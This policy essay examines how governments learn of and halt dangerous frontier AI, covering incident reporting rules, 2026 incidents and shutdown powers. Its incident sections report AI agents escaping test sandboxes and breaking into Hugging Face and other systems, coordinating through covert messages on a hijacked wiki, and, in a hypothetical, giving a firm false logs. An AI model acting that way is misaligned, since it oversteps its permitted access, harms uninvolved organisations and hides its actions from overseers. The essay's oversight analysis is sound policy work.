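Security measures can also hide dangers from people who might object to them. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to a lab's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Their central principle is to divide information so that each employee knows only what their job requires. This makes spying harder, but fewer employees can then see that separate projects are dangerous in combination.

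The public already depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, ending in April 2026, that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Such a lapse can happen even when a model's weights are secure, and a company that treated its internal operations as a state secret might never have reported it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

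Outside scrutiny is easier to reconcile with protecting model weights than with protecting research ideas. At SL3, authorised users work with the weights through software that makes them hard to copy, so an outside evaluator could test a model thoroughly without being able to take the weights. But checking for unsafe research requires people who can read internal documents and question staff. A state could vet examiners to do this, and let them report problems to an authority independent of both the lab and the agency that promotes the national AI industry. It could also publish each company's security level, and whether examiners had found serious faults, without publishing details of the defences.

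## Does the state learn of dangers in time?

Most governments have no one inside AI labs, so they learn of most dangers from developers, employees, victims or outside researchers. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI disclosed its most serious incident about ten days after it began, but outside researchers uncovered other incidents months later.

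### Who needs to know what

Publishing information helps most against misuse. Hospitals and banks can improve their defences if they learn that models can now break into well-defended networks, and independent experts can check developers' claims. Publication helps less with loss of control inside a company, because a useful account may include details that would help someone repeat the attack. A regulator can receive those details in confidence and order changes.

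Developers and states also need to warn each other. Several labs may have the same flaw, and stolen weights or an escaped agent can cross a border in seconds. Warnings matter most when weights are stolen or an agent is spreading, because one victim's warning can protect the next.

### Triggers and deadlines

The EU and California both require developers to report serious failures to officials, but their rules differ on which failures count and how quickly developers must report them.

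| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident" | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
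| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
| What it contains | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures | Little more than the date and a short description |

Under California's law, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or death. The state might therefore hear about a theft only after someone has used the model to hurt people.

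Only one kind of incident requires no harm, and it involves deception. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the Hugging Face intrusion may have met the first two conditions but probably not the third, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

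Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has risen, until someone investigates. Whether the law requires a report depends on these facts, which the report is supposed to help establish.

The deadlines are also weak because they start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report. A developer that took 60 days to notice that an agent had escaped and five more to report it would meet the European deadline for a cybersecurity breach, even though officials would learn of the escape 65 days after it happened.

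### The incidents of 2026

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | OpenAI's agents left one another messages inside the company's systems | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| Spring | OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months; in May, others targeted RubyGems, a software registry | The public learned of both only around September |
| Early July | Agents compromised OpenAI's internal software store and caused an outage | OpenAI staff, who did not grasp what it meant |
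| 11–13 July | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, then announced it | The public |
| By 31 July | Anthropic disclosed that a model had entered three organisations' systems | The public |

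Hugging Face identified the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had carried them out, but not which model. It reported the break-in to law enforcement before going public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

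Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised something was wrong. Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said the company knew nothing of the attack until it read Hugging Face's post. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed the behaviour without realising it had reached another company. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

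An automated news summary, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), lists four affected platforms besides Hugging Face. A second summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), reports that OpenAI then stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring.

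Anthropic's incident also affected uninvolved companies. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

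The wiki case involved less damage but lasted longer. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on the wiki to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no monitoring by OpenAI or the AI Office had caught this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that its leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

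### Did the EU learn from a blog post?

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post". 高 reports that Benifei used the case to urge the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Act was supposed to give officials a source of information that didn't depend on what a company chose to publish.

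The complaint may have been unfair to OpenAI. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say the company also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. A Commission official reportedly said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, but the only account of this is on an obscure website. Even if that account is accurate, the EU gained little time in OpenAI's case. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it could have given the Commission at most about a day's notice that its models were responsible.

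The Commission has since tried to find out more. Its formal requests for information asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

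In November, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred. This suggests that the companies' reports and voluntary documents had not given officials complete information. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, expects more incidents of this kind and has raised the issue with the G7, the G20 and the UN because such incidents often cross borders, according to Uuk.

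### Did the reporting duties work?

Both reporting duties were in force before the summer, but it was unclear whether either covered the most important incident.

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act required the intrusion to be reported, since the Act exempts testing before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably removed the duty to report it. However, MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and nobody has settled whether it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems.

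Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance says this required OpenAI to report serious incidents involving it. But according to OpenAI's report, much of the activity came from the other model, which the company used only for internal research. If a future escape involved only an unreleased model, the argument for a duty to report it would be much weaker.

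OpenAI's record of reporting is mixed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The researchers who exposed that incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information.

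News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, while Euractiv says it did not. Both outlets seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the deadline.

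The wiki case also shows a problem with defining incidents by the harm they cause. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so no deadline clearly applied. Yet agents that coordinate for two months without their developer stopping them are a more useful warning about loss of control than many incidents that cause damage. To prevent a catastrophe, a regulator needs to hear about such cases while they are still harmless.

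On this evidence, officials learned only part of what had happened through the duties, and later than they needed to. Public pressure may explain some of OpenAI's disclosures better than the law does. On 16 September, five days after the RubyGems revelations, the company disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and published an internal framework for reporting them faster.

### Published frameworks and whistleblowers

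A published safety framework describes what a company intends to do, so it helps officials mainly when they can compare it with what the company did. For example, if a framework promises continuous monitoring of agents, an official can ask why nobody acted on the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another starting in May. But officials would not have learned of the messages from the framework alone. California's reports on new models are also of limited help because developers publish them at release, after much of the risky internal use has taken place.

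Employees can reveal what a company has noticed but not reported. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel. But the protection from punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found the wiki by chance would have to rely on general employment law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and the takeover, though worrying, may not have looked illegal to them.

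The EU has a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, and separate channels for the public and for companies that build on a provider's model. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but European law would probably not help much if an American employer then fired them.

Whistleblowers have already influenced the American debate. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter asking the Senate for binding federal standards. They also said companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

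Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation helps when an employee understands a danger that managers want to keep quiet, as may have happened in the weeks before OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident. It would not have been enough in May and early July, when different people at the company each knew part of what had happened and no one put the parts together.

Officials can learn of many more incidents from several imperfect sources than from one. Suppose a company reports 50 per cent of its serious incidents, employees reveal 20 per cent, and victims or researchers discover 30 per cent. If these chances were independent, officials would hear of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 72 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because when a company fails to notice an incident, its employees can't report it either.

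### Objections to disclosure, and ways to meet them

Publishing a detailed account of how an agent escaped may teach criminals how to attack the same software, especially if other companies haven't repaired it. A state can reduce this danger by controlling who gets the details and when. The software's maker and the victims need the technical facts immediately, the regulator needs a full account in confidence, and the public can get a summary first and more detail after the repair. Officials may also keep too much secret. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that leading companies at a White House meeting accepted the American framework for reviewing models, which the public can't read.

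Reporting rules can also give developers a reason to hide problems. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more problems than a careless rival, and will look worse if it reports them all. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They recommend setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

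Aviation already protects people who report near misses. American pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. AI has far fewer companies, so a regulator could often guess who had sent an anonymous report. But the regulator could still promise not to fine a company over a near miss that the company reported promptly, while keeping the power to punish recklessness and cover-ups. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

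Finally, officials may receive more reports than they can read. In September, companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of bypassed guardrails and similar behaviour. If companies reported 20,000 a year and each took an hour to review, the work would occupy about 12 full-time officials, nearly a third of the AI Office's safety unit. Most of those reports would describe minor failures in tests designed to provoke them.

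Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for routine matters and rapid reports for the few emergencies. A company still trying to contain an incident could send a short notice first and a full account later. They would also let regulators update the list of reportable events, since a surprising behaviour becomes less informative once experts understand it. These suggestions are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive analysis of which reporting designs suit which circumstances, and only the EU and China had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI at the time.

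A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise US state laws that limit how far officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to respond to a national security threat. The EU's AI Act allows confidential sharing with countries outside the bloc that sign an agreement. Without such an agreement, the EU's AI Office could know about a dangerous failure at a Californian lab while officials in Washington did not.

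## Could a government stop a training run or withdraw a model?

Officials who learn of a danger in time still need a way to stop it. In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline within hours. No government has publicly ordered a developer to stop a training run, and probably no Western government has a clear legal power to do so.

### Five steps to a halt

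To halt an AI activity, a government has to complete five steps:

1. Notice the danger.
2. Hold the legal authority to act.
3. Decide to act, usually before the evidence is complete.
4. Reach the computers or the service, either directly or through a company that obeys.
5. Keep the activity stopped until the danger has passed.

The fourth step was easy in June because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and the company chose to comply with the Commerce Department's letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and that Anthropic pulled both models the same night.

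The second and third steps were weaker. Lawyers doubted the government's authority, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the technique behind the order had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

The halt lasted 18 days, although the government relaxed it for some users on 26 June. More than a hundred companies and some agencies could then use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security problems, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s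 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

In the Hugging Face intrusion a few weeks later, no legal power would have helped while nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

### Four things a government might want to stop

Stopping a training run can prevent a dangerous model from existing. It is also fairly easy to undo, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. Blocking a release keeps the model from the public, but the developer still has it. Withdrawing a deployed model prevents further misuse through the developer's service, but people can still use anything they have already obtained from it. Limiting a model's use inside the company matters most for preventing loss of control, since an agent can escape before the company releases it.

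| Activity | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Some duties apply during development, but the Commission has no clear power to stop a run abroad | No clear power | No published rule aimed at dangerous training runs |
| Release | The Commission can keep a model off the EU market; not yet used | No legal gate, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Public services need a security assessment, mainly of content |
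| Public use of a deployed model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it; not yet used | Used once, through export controls | Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules |
| Use inside the company | Disputed before release | Export rules might cover foreign employees | The rules for public services don't apply |

#### The European Union

The Commission has the clearest written power to withdraw a model. Cornelißen explains that before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This is a sensible way to handle a weak safeguard, but it would be too slow for an agent that is already spreading, so the Commission would have to use its emergency powers.

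The EU's power to withdraw a model depends on the company offering that model in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). If an American developer trained a model in Texas and used it only in-house, there would be nothing on the European market to withdraw. The Commission could threaten to exclude the company's later products, which might change its plans, but European officials could not enter the data centre to stop the run.

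Even a successful withdrawal would only partly protect Europeans. A criminal outside Europe could keep using the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A recall would also do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

#### The United States

The June order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect without the public consultation that new regulations usually require. The department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

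Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible and distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign access to the running model, which is what Anthropic described, is the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

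Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country. Commerce has also said in past guidance that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a "release" of it. Someone who sends Fable a question sees an answer, not the weights or the code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. But export rules on releases to foreigners within the United States do not cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

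On 23 June, a small legal-technology company sued over the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to rule.

Export law also cut off access for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A company with good identity checks could have complied by blocking only the restricted users. It is also hard to see how export law would apply if American citizens trained a dangerous model in the United States and sent nothing abroad.

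Other laws might fill some of these gaps. Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, ranks the Defense Production Act, export controls and the president's emergency economic powers among the most promising. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that the government could also use parts of it to regulate AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. However, AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI* finds no clear provision in the Act that would let a president stop a domestic AI system. It adds that the constitutional protection of free speech, which a court has applied to computer code, could restrict a pause. The emergency economic powers have an exception for "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

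American officials can therefore probably get a deployed model withdrawn for a few weeks, especially if the developer would rather negotiate than sue. They have no practical power to stop a domestic training run, and lawyers disagree about whether they have the legal authority to do so.

#### China

China's 2023 measures allow regulators to suspend a public AI service, mainly because of its content. This power doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only in-house.

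The Chinese government could probably do more than its written rules provide for. A Chinese developer would be unwise to refuse an informal instruction from the central government to stop a training run, even if the measures didn't authorize it. Officials can use an informal power quickly, but outsiders can't tell what would prompt them to use it, or whether they would use it against a dangerous model that was ahead of its American rivals.

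### Reaching the computers

If a developer can't or won't stop a system, the government has to find someone else who can. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses. The developer or the company using the system first monitors it, then cuts its network connections and cancels its passwords, and then shuts down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can shut down the facility. After that, authorities can try to force internet companies to disconnect it and, as a last resort, cut its electricity.

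Each response can fail. An agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on computers the developer doesn't control. Blocking every network connection means getting orders to many private companies, and missing one could keep the agent online. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

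In one example, a medium-sized firm adapts an AI agent for commercial hacking and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while giving the firm false logs. The original developer has licensed out the model and has no control over the adapted version. To stop the agent, officials would have to identify the right building and would probably need a court order.

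Grid operators don't have the authority either. PJM, the largest American grid operator, says it cannot currently curtail power to data centres by itself, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. It has proposed making data centres switch to their own generators when electricity runs short, but those generators would also keep an unwanted agent running. A bill before Congress would have the cybersecurity agency CISA order labs to install shutdown controls, though CyberScoop doubts that the problem is so simple.

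A large training run is much easier to find than an escaped agent, because it needs an enormous data centre, whereas a finished model can run on far less hardware at many more sites. Training would therefore be the easiest activity to stop physically, but it is also the one over which governments have the weakest legal powers. Their powers are stronger once a model is in use, but by then they may no longer know where the computers running it are.

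### How much does delay matter?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-related tasks. If that pace continues, the growth over *t* months is:

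growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

This gives about 1.2-fold growth in one month and tenfold growth in twelve. In November, the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At this pace, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later.

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its models after the June order | Hours | Almost none |
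| The government clears GPT-5.6 for wide release | 12 days | 1.08-fold |
| The June export controls stay in force | 18 days | 1.12-fold |
| A developer's minimum time to answer the EU's preliminary findings before a fine | 21 days | 1.14-fold |
| The longest voluntary federal review before release | 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack, counted from its agents' first messages | 69 days | 1.5-fold |
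| New York's frontier law takes effect after signing | About 12 months | Tenfold |

By this measure, a hearing or review that takes a few weeks makes little difference. The long delays come from failing to notice a problem and from passing a law. If a legislature waits for an emergency before creating a power to stop a training run or withdraw a model, the models it writes rules for will be out of date by the time the rules apply.

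Task length is an imperfect measure of danger, though. A model could get much better at long programming jobs without learning anything useful about pathogens, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it let the model overcome the last obstacle in an attack. The trend also describes the best available models, so it doesn't apply to a model that a government has stopped, which does not improve while switched off.

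How quickly a government must act against an escaped agent depends on how fast the agent can copy itself or break into other systems. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got online from a training sandbox. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

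### Agreed limits on capability

A government could avoid some emergency decisions if developers had agreed in advance where to stop. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

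Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that gave each of these a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would score lower. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computing power while a model is still training, so a limit based on it could apply before the model is finished.

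Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This objection seems strong, because practice at breaking into networks can make a model a better hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

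Combining measures would make them harder to game. Labs could, for example, use perplexity as an early warning, then test a model's ability to hack, assist with weapons or work unsupervised before it passed a limit. But this would bring back the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, and someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

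The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, has proposed a treaty with limits based on computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the number of operations used in training. The members would track AI chips and check what people used them for, so that neither country would have to trust the other. The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better methods could allow developers to train a dangerous model while staying below the cap.

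Computing power is easier to verify than capability because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed cap on computing power would gradually stop working as training methods improved. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 every year. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would then have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ after three years to give the same protection. Inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips, and if Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is roughly right, governments can't yet track chips well enough to do that. Even according to the proposal, the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

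### Would a halt just move the work to rivals?

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. OpenAI raised a related concern when it limited GPT-5.6, saying that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default".

How much a halt hurts a developer's position depends on how long it lasts and how far ahead the developer is. If American labs were six months ahead of Chinese ones, an 18-day halt of all their work would use up about a tenth of the lead. The June order set them back less than that, since it restricted access to two models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. A one-year halt would leave them six months behind, unless China stopped too.

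Stopping a single company's model may do little if competitors offer the same abilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. If Anthropic was right, the order mostly sent customers to its competitors. A narrow rule would help by letting the government halt a model only if it had a specified dangerous ability that people could not already get elsewhere, and by requiring the government to treat every developer's models the same way.

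A joint halt is the best answer to the objection that rivals would keep going, but it is also the hardest kind of halt to arrange. Several leading developers have endorsed the idea in principle. Even before there is a treaty, a government can prepare by building the means to check that its own developers have stopped and to prove this to other countries. Without those means, other countries will find it hard to believe its offer to stop if they do.

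### Could the power be abused?

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to control the company. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Fortune noted that the threat of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans to go public. In October, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

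None of this proves that the June order was a punishment. The administration said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But the government published no standard that outsiders could use to check either account. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation 2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary preapproval system. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) had already criticised the programme for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that outsiders still could not tell whether the secret testing framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

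The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says a president could use such a system to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or to hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. The think tank accepts, however, that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make the power temporary, require the government to disclose its use, guarantee court review and perhaps give itself a way to overrule the president.

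Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a power to block dangerous models, based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory government testing of the most capable models before release, but the testers could only recommend changes, not block a release. If they missed their deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model.

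OpenAI's proposal would prevent officials from abusing the power to approve models. It would also leave the public unprotected if a developer published a bad test result and released the model anyway. If developers could release a model once a testing deadline passed, even if testing was unfinished, a company that wanted to avoid testing would have a reason to lobby for a smaller testing agency.

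Court review is a better safeguard, and it doesn't have to slow down an emergency halt. A law could let officials stop a model immediately for two weeks, for example, but require a judge's approval to extend the order. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. The model would stay off during the case, so the delay would cost the developer some revenue but would not expose the public to it. A company that expected a fair hearing would also have less reason to hide a dangerous flaw from the government.

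## How can political will be observed?

A legal power to stop a dangerous model protects nobody if officials are unwilling to use it, and legislators who fear a powerful industry may never create it. People often blame such failures on a lack of political will, but usually only afterwards. This led the political scientist Linda Hammergren to complain in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence".

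An assessor who infers political will from success can explain any outcome afterwards but can't predict what a state will do next. For example, if someone says that the EU regulated frontier AI because it had the will to, and cites the regulation itself as proof of that will, no event could show that they are wrong.

Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, define it as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular policy solution to a particular problem. They divide it into four conditions:

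1. Enough decision makers support the policy to get it adopted, including those who could veto it.
2. They understand the problem in the same way, and it is on the formal agenda.
3. They are committed to the policy and not just paying lip service to it.
4. They agree on a solution that they think could work.

These conditions can fail separately. For example, everyone in a parliament may fear AI-designed pathogens, but half the members may want to license developers and the other half may want to rely on lawsuits. Such a parliament recognises the problem but has no agreed solution.

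### Signs chosen in advance

Nobody can observe commitment directly, so an assessor needs signs, and has to choose them before knowing the outcome. Four seem useful:

- **Money:** the state pays for safety staff and testing out of its regular budget.
- **Costs to domestic firms:** its rules delay products or add expenses for companies that employ its own voters.
- **Action against a national champion:** it uses its powers on a company whose success it treats as a national interest.
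- **Survival:** its safety measures outlast a change of government.

These signs are more informative than speeches because a government with little interest in safety would have to give up a lot to fake them. Suppose 90 per cent of committed governments and 80 per cent of uncommitted ones sign declarations on AI safety, while 30 per cent of committed governments and 5 per cent of uncommitted ones restrict a national champion. An assessor who initially puts the chance that a government is committed at 50 per cent should raise it to 53 per cent if the government signs a declaration (0.9 ÷ 1.7), but to 86 per cent if it restricts a national champion (0.3 ÷ 0.35). If the government restricts nobody, the estimate falls only to 42 per cent, because many committed governments never have occasion to impose a restriction.

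A government can also impose costs for reasons unrelated to safety, so an assessor has to check what the measure was for. The sign must come before the outcome it is used to predict, or the reasoning becomes circular again.

### The US Senate in autumn 2026

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several bipartisan efforts to regulate AI followed within a week. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

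The most ambitious proposal came from two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their draft would have given developers a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft covered only the most advanced models, let companies challenge a decision in federal court and overrode state AI laws. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

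| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Warner–Schatz bill | Keep safety plans, give an AI Safety Board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | The board would set enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
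| Kennedy's bill | Build in a shutdown switch | The company | Kennedy planned to seek quick passage on 16 September; it has not become law |
| Lieu–Moran bill, in the House | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July; not enacted |

The two shutdown bills differ in the most important case, when a company doesn't want to stop. Republican senator John Kennedy's bill would leave control of the switch with the company, while the House bill would let the government order a shutdown (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Kennedy thought that his idea was the only feasible one in the near term and that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

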